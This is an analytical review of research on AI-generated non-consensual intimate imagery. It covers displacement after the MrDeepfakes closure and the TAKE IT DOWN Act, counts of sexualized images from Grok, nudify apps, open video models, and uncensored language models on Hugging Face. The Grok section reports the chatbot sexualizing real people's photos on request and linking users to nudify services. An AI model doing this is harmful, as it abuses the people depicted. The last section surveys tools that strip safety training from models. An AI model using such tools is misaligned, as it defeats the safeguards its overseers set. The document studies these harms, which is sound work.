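Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro name only one of the three sites, 4chan, to avoid sending visitors to the other two. Website A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users. Its fakes subforum accepts only depictions of people who meet certain criteria for fame, so nearly everything posted there is NCII. Website B is an image-sharing site whose users tag their own posts. On 4chan, the researchers counted posts on a board where people ask others to find or make sexual material. They counted a contributor as newly active if that person had posted nothing for two months.

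| Weekly count | Average gap after April 28 | Ratio of squared errors | Placebo rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, posts in fakes subforum | +737.1 | 79.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111.2 | 25.8 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +102.7 | 68.0 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active "AI-generated" contributors | +11.1 | 15.4 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
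| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17.0 | 6.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −64.8 | 27.1 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, posts on the request board | +3,294.2 | 43.4 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The increases on Website A and 4chan are large, at about half of the fakes subforum's average weekly post volume over the study and about a third of the request board's. The increase in "AI-generated" posts on Website B is about 11 percent of their average weekly volume. The study gives no confidence intervals because its method does not produce conventional standard errors, so the true effects could differ considerably from these averages.

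The 4chan comparison had only ten boards left, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.1. The study marks this result as significant because it reached that minimum, which is a generous standard. But chance is an unlikely explanation for the results as a whole, because subforums on three separate sites all ranked first. The cause of the increases is much harder to determine.

The 4chan figure counts every post on the board, including replies. The researchers judged that 86.1 percent of a sample of 1,000 opening posts were requests for synthetic sexual images of real people, mostly private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates. Threads averaged about 12 posts, so 3,294 extra posts a week correspond to roughly 280 extra threads, and about 240 extra requests if the proportion of requests stayed constant. The sample covers the whole period, so we can't tell from it whether that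 proportion changed.

Activity stayed at or above the projection for six of the seven counts. "Celebrities" posts on Website B fell below it, although the placebo test does not distinguish the shortfall from ordinary variation. The paper's summary nevertheless states that activity stayed at or above the projection on every site.

Website B also provides the weakest evidence about NCII, because posts tagged "AI-generated" don't necessarily depict real people and posts tagged "Celebrities" aren't necessarily fake. The tag closest to NCII is "Fakes," which Website B uses for images altered to look like someone else, and its use barely changed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that some uploaders may have changed their tagging. If uploaders switched from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated" for the same kinds of pictures, the first count would fall and the second would rise without any change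 in what they posted.

### Three starting dates and one crowded spring

The increases began at different times. Posts in Website A's fakes subforum started to rise above the projection in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed. On Website B, "AI-generated" posts dipped slightly after the closure and rose sharply only from mid-June. Posts on the 4chan board exceeded their projection right after the House vote, but 4chan had been offline until three days before the vote, and activity on its boards didn't return to normal until about May 19.

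Abadie recommends moving the start date back when people may have reacted in advance. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore repeated the Website A analysis with March 16 as the start, and the average gap in posts hardly changed, at 762.7. The ratio of squared errors rose from 79.1 to 634.9, largely because the "before" period no longer included weeks when the gap was already growing. This is good evidence that something changed in March, but it cannot have been the closure unless users somehow knew about it in advance.

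The researchers suggest that users anticipated the US law or were responding to the UK's Online Safety Act, which required sites to complete a risk assessment by March 16. They treat the different starting dates as a sign that users adapted in stages, but the dates would also differ if the sites had grown for unrelated reasons.

Improvement in AI tools could also explain the gap, and this study design cannot rule that out. A better image generator would increase the number of fakes and leave most other pornography unaffected, so it would produce the same gap as displacement would. Matching the donors to the fakes subforum before April 28 accounts for growth up to that date but not for any later acceleration.

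The calendar for spring 2025 shows how many other changes fell close to the two events.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 16 | UK deadline for sites to assess the risk of illegal content |
| April 14 to 25 | 4chan is offline |
| April 23 | Civitai tightens its rules and stops letting users earn money from content depicting real people |
| April 28 | The House passes the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
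| May 5 | MrDeepfakes announces its closure |
| May 19 | President Trump signs the act, and the criminal ban takes effect |
| May 22 | Civitai bans models and images of real people |
| May 23 | Civitai stops taking cards |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the vote and the closure as a single compound event and acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of either. By late May, each weekly gap combines the effects of everything in the table. On Website A, the closure could have added 900 posts a week while the law deterred 163, which gives the observed gap of 737. The data would fit equally well if the closure added 100 posts, better tools added 637, and the law had no effect.

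Any estimate of the effect of Civitai's ban has the same problem. More frequent data would not help much, because people take weeks to find a new site or learn a new tool.

Data on who was affected would help more. Civitai's ban mainly affected people who wanted images of a person for whom the site hosted a model, while the closure of MrDeepfakes affected its users regardless of whom they targeted. If some MrDeepfakes users kept their usernames, researchers could look for the same names among new contributors to Website A. The study does not report such a match.

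### Donors exposed to the same law

Synthetic control also assumes that the event does not affect the donors. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers real images as well as fakes, and Website B's donors include categories such as "Voyeur" and "Homemade," which may well contain real images posted without consent. If the law discouraged people from posting those, the projection would fall and the fakes would seem to have increased. Suppose that in the invented example, donor X had dropped to 90 posts after the event and donor Y to 180, while the fakes subforum stayed at 143. The projection would be 117, and the analyst would wrongly report an increase of 26 posts.

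The estimate could also err in the other direction. People who came to Website A from MrDeepfakes may also have posted in Website A's ordinary celebrity subforum, which would raise the projection and hide part of the increase in fakes.

Abadie advises dropping donors that the event may have affected, or at least working out the direction of the bias. Here, the analyst could repeat the calculation using only donors that the law hardly affects, such as cartoons. Abadie also sees a major advantage of the method in letting readers inspect the weights and judge each comparison for themselves. The deepfake paper does not report its weights, so readers can't tell how much the projections depend on the doubtful categories.

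The synthetic control for Website B may also be overfitted, because the researchers had about 65 donors but only 25 weeks of data from before the vote. With that many donors, an average can match the past partly by luck and then diverge. The placebo tests offer some protection, since the same luck would affect the donors' own synthetic controls.

### Movement between sites or overall growth

To show displacement, a study would need to observe activity falling in one place and the same people, or at least the same amount of activity, appearing in another. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro observed only the places where activity might have moved. They also cite lifetime totals for MrDeepfakes from earlier research, which make it unlikely that the site's contributors account for the whole increase.

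Over about seven years, 1,880 people made 48,734 media posts on MrDeepfakes, an average of 134 a week. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week. It also gained about 2,560 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks after the vote, more than had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes. The comparison is rough because MrDeepfakes was probably busier in its last year than on average, one post can contain a single picture or many, and the count of newly active contributors can include the same person twice. Some people who had only watched videos on MrDeepfakes may also have started posting elsewhere. Even so, much of the increase probably came from people who had never contributed to MrDeepfakes.

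The paper also describes "clear net growth" because each of the three sites had more activity in the study year than MrDeepfakes had in its lifetime. This comparison shows that the three sites are large, but not that total activity across all sites grew. For Website B, the comparison also depends on combining tags that overlap and include real photographs of celebrities. Its "AI-generated" posts alone numbered 43,981 in the study period, fewer than the MrDeepfakes total.

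The total across all sites could even have fallen. If MrDeepfakes and unobserved sites and chat groups together lost 6,000 posts a week, and these three sites gained 4,000, researchers watching only the three would see a surge while the total dropped by 2,000. Views may also have changed differently from posts, and part of the harm to the person depicted depends on how many people see the video. Website A shows its fakes subforum only to people who register, so a video there may reach fewer people than it would have on a site that anyone could find through a search engine.

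Earlier closures make displacement plausible. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite a 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, who found that advertising on offshore sites rose within months after two large US sex advertising sites closed in 2018.

The study's best-supported finding is that neither the vote nor the closure caused a large, lasting drop in the sharing of fakes on Website A or in requests on 4chan. This finding covers the first five months, when few people had reason to expect prosecution and platforms did not yet have to remove anything.

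### Takedown duties since May 2026

The platform duties took effect on May 19, 2026. Platforms now have 48 hours after a valid request to remove an image and any identical copies they know of. Victims can file complaints about platforms that ignore these requests, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency that enforces the duties.

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found some way to report such images on all but one. It checked only for reporting forms and did not test whether platforms removed the images. The 16 were mainstream services such as TikTok and Discord, while the largest increases in the 2025 study were on sites where the new duties may have little effect. Website A has no formal removal process, and its registration records point to Belize. Posts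 on 4chan usually disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a removal request.

Federal prosecutors have also begun to use the criminal ban. In May 2026, the Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* announced charges against two men who had allegedly published about 470 albums depicting some 140 women since the day the ban took effect. In June, the government seized two domains that hosted hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes, the first such seizure under the act, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. The newsletter Court Watch counted three successful prosecutions by July, all of people who had targeted several women, as reported in Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026).

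If the allegations against the two men are true, the ban did not deter them. But prosecutors can charge only people who published something, so these cases don't show how many others stopped. The paper *It Takes a Forum* reports that 4chan users knew the law applies to platforms and to people who share the images, but not to those who request them or teach others to make them. The paper also states that such laws only moved users to other platforms, but for this it cites earlier research, not its own data.

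The act may also lead platforms to remove too much. Fines can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC. Riana Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the large fines, short deadline and legal protection for mistaken removals all push platforms to delete whatever someone reports. Some of the deleted images will therefore be consensual or not intimate at all, so false reports could inflate any count of removals.

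The June 2026 seizure would allow another test like the one in 2025, this time with a known cause for the closure. The timing again complicates the test, because the platform duties and the first of these arrests came about three weeks earlier.

### What a test of a model release would need

Hawkins and colleagues charted the jump in likeness models after the release of Flux but did not project what would have happened without it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not study the effect of releasing a model, but their design could be applied to a release, with a fakes subforum as the affected unit. It would need better donors and a longer record.

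Ordinary pornography is a poor donor here because it doesn't respond to general progress in AI. The ideal donor would be a kind of AI-made material that benefits from the same progress but that the new model cannot produce. If the release were an image generator, fake videos might work, but the projection would be too low if people switched from making videos to trying the new image model.

The release would also need several quiet months before it and some quiet weeks after. Such periods are rare, and the effect of an open-weight model builds up slowly as people publish fine-tunes and guides. The longer a researcher waits for the full effect, the more likely another release will interfere. Abadie also warns that the method cannot detect an effect no larger than the outcome's ordinary fluctuations. Averaging results across ten or more releases could partly overcome both problems, since unrelated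 events would tend to cancel out.

For Flux, the data would have to go back further, because the 2025 study's series begins in November 2024, three months after Flux was released. Old threads on Website A and public archives of 4chan might supply the missing months, although moderators and uploaders will have deleted some posts.

Counting forum posts has an advantage over counting model files or tracing images to a base model. If someone switches from a hosted service to the new open-weight model and makes the same number of fakes, the number of posts stays the same, as it should, because the release has not added to the harm.

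## Hosted services as the comparison: Grok, nudify apps and video generators

The uplift of an open-weight model depends on what abusers could have used instead, and around January 2026 a great many of them used Grok, a hosted service. Grok is a chatbot with a closed image model, made by xAI, the company that owns the social network X. Anyone on X could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread.

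### Counting Grok's images

X introduced the feature for altering real photographs on December 29, 2025, according to The Independent. Interest surged two days later, when Elon Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) counted 4.4 million images that Grok posted from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. At least 41 percent were sexualized images of women, which implies about 1.8 million in all.

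The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, reached a higher figure. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted check classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualized. That scales up to 3.0 million sexualized images. The sample also included 101 sexualized images that probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,000.

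Sampling error is small for the first figure and proportionally larger for the second. For a random sample of 20,000 images, the 65 percent figure has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or 31,000 images in the estimated total. The margin on the 101 images is about 20 either way, so the total for children could be from 19,000 to 28,000.

Definitions matter much more. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or a sexual position, including men, whether or not the person was real or had consented. The Times counted only images of women. The Independent reports that almost two million of CCDH's images showed women, so the two estimates nearly agree when limited to women.

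Other counts vary more widely. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of 20,000 images collected from December 25 to January 1. A manual check found 30 images of very young-looking women or girls in minimal attire, less than a third of the 101 that CCDH found in a sample of the same size. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), and TechSpot (2026) gives her estimate of their share as 85 percent. Her two figures imply about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, compared with an average of 20,000 from the Times total. Oh may have picked a slower day or missed many images. At the low end, Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a company that found roughly one non-consensual image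 a minute on December 31 in the part of the stream it observed, compared with CCDH's average of 190 a minute.

Despite these differences, the increase was clearly enormous. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualized pictures of women, Grok's output of such pictures would have risen by about 1.5 million in nine days. None of the estimates gives the number of people depicted, which could be much smaller because users often asked for several versions of the same photograph.

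### After the restrictions

X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on January 8 or 9 (reports differ). On January 14, according to Futurism, X said the account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing and X would block such images where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues noted that these restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

Requests on X then fell sharply. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. More than half came in roughly the two weeks before January 11. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. The search missed many requests, since Grok made far more images than that, but this could explain the fall only if the search missed a much larger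 share in March than in earlier months.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) found in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok was still complying, although the institute thought it had stopped. They collected two million public Grok conversations from February 19 to March 27 and were able to examine 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image and Grok produced one. That is 3.05 percent of the 50,041, or 2.94 percent without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person depicted.

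The range from 2.94 to 3.05 percent leaves out sampling error, which adds about 0.15 points either way. It also leaves out another 1,436 conversations whose images the researchers could no longer retrieve. If users or X had deleted all of those images because they were abusive, the share would be 5.8 percent.

The estimates that 41 or 65 percent of Grok's images were abusive can't be compared directly with the later figure of 3 percent, because Fontana and colleagues used a much stricter definition and their reviewer rejected 42 percent of what the AI model had flagged. They also had no data from before the restrictions. A rough comparison of all image-making is more informative. At least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in Bouchaud's late-December sample asked for an image, whereas Grok produced one in 2.5 percent of the later conversations. Along with the drop in requests, this suggests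 that public abuse through Grok fell a great deal but continued. The restrictions probably caused much of the fall, although the novelty was also wearing off.

### Nudify apps and the models behind them

Nudify apps are hosted services that turn an uploaded photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual video. Customers need no technical skill, and after a few free images they typically pay 10 to 50 cents for each one. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites offering this, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month. There are fewer operators than sites. Among 28 sites examined more closely, at least 12 groups of sites each appeared to share an owner.

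The available figures do not show a reliable trend. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten leading sites received just over 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4 percent in six months. The institute's top ten received 161 million visits from December to February, or about 54 million a month. Most of that gap probably comes from which sites were counted, because the institute included face-swapping and general editing tools that lacked safeguards against sexual use.

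Visits are also a poor guide to the number of images. Many visitors will leave when asked to pay, and Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) found that some advertised services seemed not to deliver the promised nudes. On the other hand, website traffic leaves out the bots that provide the same service inside Telegram.

Some people may have moved from Grok to these apps. In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 report from the research company Graphika, Patane describes X users asking Grok which app had made an image, and Grok replying with links to nudify services. But links on X accounted for only 1.3 million of the 161 million visits to the institute's top ten sites, or less than 1 percent. People could also have searched for an app after Grok refused them, but the published three-month totals would not show any jump in January.

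The most important unknown for estimating uplift is how many of these apps run on open-weight models. The institute says that they are typically built on models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes more than 200 services as building on open-source models. This is plausible, since a company like OpenAI could cut off a nudify app that used its models. But neither publication reports how many apps use each model. The institute's technical survey covered payments, hosting and domain registration, which reveal little about the software that generates the images.

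If most apps run on open weights, comparing "open" with "hosted" abuse will understate the role of open models, as it does with the subscription sites that the IWF found. Seized servers could show whether the apps run on open weights, because they would contain the model files.

### One image, several causes

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies 11 kinds of technology that contribute to this abuse, including training datasets, models, apps, search engines and payment processors. One corporate group supplied Grok's model, its interface and the platform where its output was published. A nudify app can involve more parties, since one company may have trained the base model and an unrelated person may have fine-tuned it, while the app's operator rents servers from another company and takes payment through yet another.

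Each of these can therefore be recorded as the source of the same image. A detector that identifies image generators would attribute it to Stable Diffusion. A study of model hubs would count the fine-tune, a consumer regulator would name the app, and a criminal court would convict the user. Adding these records together would count the image four times.

Uplift also has to be calculated separately for each contributor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an app's customers make 1,000 images in a month. If the fine-tune disappeared, the operator could replace it, and customers would still make 980. If the payment processor withdrew, they would make 700, and if the app closed, they would make 500 with other apps. The uplifts are then 20, 300 and 500, although all three contributed to every image. Removing the contributor that is easiest to identify may therefore prevent the fewest images.

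Legal responsibility follows different rules. A user who chooses a victim is just as much to blame even if another tool would have worked equally well. X put the responsibility on users, telling reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Arkansas, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that lets its attorney general sue developers of image generators that lack reasonable safeguards. Ding and colleagues note that several US states have criminalized the creation of such images without clearly defining who counts as the creator.

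### Do developers' choices predict misuse?

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can foresee misuse when they train a realistic video model on data that includes pornography, add no lasting safeguards and publish the weights. The paper counts search results for the names of ten popular families of open-weight video models, both in places with sexual content and in places with non-sexual content. It then divides each model's share of the sexual results by its share of the non-sexual results. A ratio above 1 means that the model is disproportionately associated with sexual content.

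| Model | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio for models on Civitai and an archive | Ratio for videos on Civitai | Safeguards the developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | One sentence on filtering training data |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data | License terms only |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | License terms only |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | None |
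| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Unspecified filtering and testing |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | no data | Testing for sexual content |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no data | None |

The paper describes the first four models as disproportionately used for sexual content, but only Wan has a ratio above 1 on every measure. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a detector attributed 66.5 percent of the sexual videos on a 4chan board to Wan. Wan also accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos on Civitai, but it accounted for 91 percent of the other videos there, so its general popularity explains most of that share.

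Wan's ratio of 2.54 on Reddit already adjusts for popularity, so it may reflect the model's quality instead. People who make sexual deepfakes may care more than other users about realistic bodies, or about animating a single photograph, and would then favor whichever model does this best. Kamachee and colleagues did not measure quality. A researcher could compare the ratios with independent quality scores, hardware requirements and release dates, but ten models are too few to separate their effects.

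Developers' reported safeguards do not predict the ratios well. Alibaba said it had filtered Wan's training data, while Mochi 1's developer reported no safeguards and Mochi 1 has very low ratios. Of the seven developers that reported no technical safeguards, only the maker of Stable Video Diffusion had a model with a ratio above 1 on Reddit. Kamachee and colleagues take Wan as evidence that weak filtering can fail. They may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if misuse of an unfiltered model counts as support for it and misuse of a filtered one is blamed on a weak filter. They also acknowledge that developers disclosed too little for a direct test.

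The paper's better evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained version 1 on barely filtered web data, then removed adult content from the data for version 2. Civitai had 37,075 sexual fine-tunes of version 1 and only 186 of version 2. It had 19,015 of the later SDXL, which the paper suggests was again trained on sexual material.

Most of this drop reflects version 2's general unpopularity. The paper gives the ratio of sexual to other fine-tunes as 0.49 for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2, which implies about 76,000 non-sexual fine-tunes for version 1 and 930 for version 2. Sexual fine-tunes fell by a factor of about 200 and the others by a factor of about 80, so the decline specific to sexual content was only about 2.5-fold. The filter may also have caused some of the unpopularity, since some users said they abandoned version 2 because it could not make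 sexual images. Others complained that it was also bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles.

Even a filter that works perfectly on one model may have little effect on total abuse. Version 1 was still available, so people who wanted sexual images could keep using it. The study shows which models people choose for sexual content, much of which depicts nobody real. It does not estimate how much abuse a developer would have prevented by choosing differently.

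### Substitution and addition

An open model can substitute for a hosted tool that someone would otherwise have used, or it can add to the abuse by reaching new perpetrators or new victims. If N people are victims of images made with open models, and a share s of them would have been victims anyway, then

uplift = N × (1 − s).

With 10,000 victims, the uplift is 1,000 if s is 90 percent and 7,000 if s is 30 percent. The value of s also changes over time. An open image editor released in early January 2026 would have competed with a permissive Grok, while the same editor released in February would have had fewer substitutes on X.

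Existing evidence gives only hints about s. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found 16,876 requests for sexual images on the 4chan board over 41 days and matched 22.6 percent of them with a response. The people asking could have paid a nudify app less than a dollar, but they asked strangers, who often used open models. Some of them would probably not have paid, and in those cases open models added to the harm. Open models are also likely to add harm when offenders avoid hosted services because operators can trace them. They are more likely to substitute for a hosted service when a classmate wants one fake nude and can find an app through a search engine.

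Researchers could use the restrictions on Grok to measure how readily its users switched to other tools, by checking whether daily figures for nudify sites, open-model downloads and forum requests rose as activity on X fell. Users of open models may be more or less willing to switch to hosted ones. To study that switch, researchers could interview convicted offenders or examine their devices to learn which tools they tried first and what they did when a tool blocked a request. Convicted offenders are not typical of all users, but their records would show the order of events.

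Repeated surveys would capture the abuse that victims know about, regardless of the tool used. Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* cites a Thorn survey in which 6 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said that someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes. If open models' share of the images rose over several years while that percentage stayed flat, open models would more likely be replacing hosted tools than adding to the abuse. If both rose, open models could have added to the abuse, though better hosted tools could also have caused the increase.

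### Ease of access and permanence

Some people consider hosted access the greater danger because it is so easy. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told the Times that earlier nudifying tools had never had Grok's reach or ease of use. The Times estimate supports him for the short term, with Grok making about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day for nine days. A community using open models to make 2,000 a day would need two and a half years to match that total. But private output from nudify apps could be just as large, and nobody outside the companies can count it.

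Others worry more about open weights because nobody can withdraw them. X could restrict Grok within about two weeks. Suspending nine accounts would also have stopped the users responsible for a fifth of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed. On the 4chan board, 61 people posted a fifth of the sexual images and videos, but banning them would leave the models on their computers.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get around them. They cite research in which removing links to pirated media from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. The comparison is imperfect because people seeking fake nudes of a classmate have no legal version to turn to, as film pirates do. But the finding supports the idea that many casual users give up when a tool becomes harder to find, and the teenagers who make these images are often casual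 users.

Nudify apps are as easy to use as Grok, but their operators don't want to restrict them. If the apps run on open weights, shutting one down leaves its model available to the next. In that case, the permanence of released weights matters mainly because it lets operators keep offering easy tools, and much of the harm that open weights add could be done by people who have never downloaded a model.

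## Language models with safety training removed on Hugging Face

Uncensored language models no longer refuse harmful requests because someone has removed their safety training. They are easier to trace to applications than the image models behind nudify apps, because many people who build on them publish code that includes the model's name. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), a census by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted these models on Hugging Face and the applications on GitHub that use them.

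### Originals, copies and applications

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms associated with uncensored models and reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30 percent as irrelevant. The rest, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026, included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies. The originals averaged 2.4 copies each, but one account's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. The others averaged just under two.

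Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. The largest takes requests from the public, and another converts so many models of every kind that uncensored ones are incidental to its work. 10a Labs argues that the copies keep a model available after its original disappears, and that action affecting a few repackagers would reach more of the supply than action affecting the 1,055 or more accounts that make originals. One of the three repackagers has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says these persist elsewhere as further copies but doesn't report how many of the 936 it found, a count that would have directly tested its argument.

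On GitHub, the company found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 (25 percent) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It classed none as benign, although 16 percent are tools for processing documents. The malicious category is broad because it includes content that exploits the absence of safeguards, which could cover legal erotic fiction. Cybersecurity tools and malware generators together number 266, so at least 145 of the 411 malicious applications are neither.

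Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found a much smaller malicious share the year before. Two reviewers examined GitHub projects and identified 229 applications built on uncensored models. They considered most of them benign and 14 (6 percent) malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. The paper's abstract refers to "hundreds of malicious applications," but the body identifies 57, of which 14 are on GitHub and 43 are websites, and a separate 32 listings on underground forums. The total reaches the hundreds only if it includes applications that use uncensored models but aren't malicious.

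Most of the applications in the newer census probably have few users. GitHub users star projects they like or want to find again, and the applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each.

### The tool that arrived in November 2025

Until late 2025, removing a model's safety training took some expertise. Then a developer released a free tool that automates the work, which can now take as little as a few minutes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October and 132 in November, when they accounted for 55.5 percent of new originals. The average number of originals published rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before the release to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

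Like the release of Flux, this was a natural experiment with a known starting date, and here the size of the jump is public. The November figures imply that people also published about 106 originals by other means that month, slightly more than the earlier average, so the tool seems mostly to have added to the total rather than replaced other methods. If its share stayed near 55 percent, other methods produced about 150 originals a month over the whole later period and accounted for a quarter of the increase. The split is uncertain because 10a Labs could not identify the technique behind a fifth of the originals. The earlier average may also be too low, since the search would have missed models that their makers or Hugging Face had already deleted, but deletions are unlikely to explain such a sudden change.

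Developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, months before the tool existed, so the tool cannot have caused it. A shortage of models probably wasn't holding developers back either. If it had been, there should have been little growth before the supply nearly quadrupled and more applications afterward. At the average rate, developers could already choose from about 1,600 originals by mid-2025, and another thousand similar models would have made little difference to most of them.

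10a Labs concludes that ease of installation mattered more. It points to Ollama, a popular program that runs language models on a user's own computer and has its own model registry. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14 percent mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 30 percent of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family's place in Ollama's registry.

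The timing is good evidence that the tool did not start the growth in applications, but weaker evidence that Ollama did. 10a Labs says the growth coincided with the "maturation" of Ollama, but it gives no date or measure for this and doesn't show whether the share of applications using Ollama rose with the total. Other things changed in the same period. AI coding assistants improved a great deal in 2025, which made any application quicker to build. Chinese developers released strong new open-weight models, and their models' share of new uncensored uploads rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025.

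Self-hosting was also common well beyond this community. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 self-hosted language-model services reachable from the public internet. The paper describes a rapid expansion but leaves analysis of trends over time to later work.

A comparison with ordinary applications would help separate these explanations. Better coding assistants should increase both the number of applications that call a hosted model and the number that run one through Ollama, whereas easier local installation should increase only the second group. If both groups grew fivefold between mid-2024 and late 2025, Ollama would be a poor explanation for the growth among uncensored applications. 10a Labs does not report monthly counts for 2026, which would also show whether Ollama had a delayed effect, since an application can take months to build.

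The tool also changes what a rule aimed at hubs would achieve. When removing safety training was difficult, most people could not have made the uncensored models that hubs hosted. Now someone with modest skills can make one at home, so deleting the hosted copies would affect that person less, though it would still inconvenience everyone else. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar distinction in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. He said that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from distributing finished models to anyone on a mass scale.

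### Why three studies counted 3,471, 8,608 and 11,598

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face in July 2025, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 that September. Uncensored models almost certainly became more common, but the studies counted different things, so putting these figures in date order with the 3,471 originals would suggest a 70 percent drop in eight months.

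| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline count | 11,598 | 8,608 | 3,471 |
| Data collected up to | July 1, 2025 | September 9, 2025 | early March 2026 |
| Repackaged copies | Included (8,647) | Included (roughly half) | Counted separately (8,164) |
| What qualifies | Any model without adequate safeguards | Any text model that matches the keywords and passes a filter | A model whose safety behavior someone deliberately changed |
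| Method of sorting | A classifier that uses links between related models | Fixed rules | GPT-5 |

Copies account for most of the gap. Lin and colleagues attribute only 2,168 of their models to training, fine-tuning or direct editing of a model's weights. 10a Labs' monthly average implies about 1,960 originals by the end of October 2025, before the tool appeared. These figures are close partly by chance, because Lin and colleagues' data go back to 2022 and the newer census starts in 2024. Even so, the studies differ much less in their counts of originals than in their headline numbers.

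Lin and colleagues' definition of uncensored models includes models that never had safety training to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model with about 20 million downloads. Seven general-purpose models from the Mistral, GPT-Neo and GPT-J families account for roughly 40 percent of the study's downloads. Using the download total to measure demand for uncensored models would therefore count a great deal of ordinary use.

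Sokhansanj's keywords include "roleplay," "unlock" and "unsafe," which can describe models with their safety training intact. The study also kept ambiguous cases. One of the accounts with the most models in the study's data is called AlignmentResearch, which suggests that some of the 8,608 models came from people studying safety.

The classifiers add an error of unknown size. If precision is the share of selected models that truly belong in a count, and recall is the share of qualifying models that the search finds, then

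true number = reported number × precision ÷ recall.

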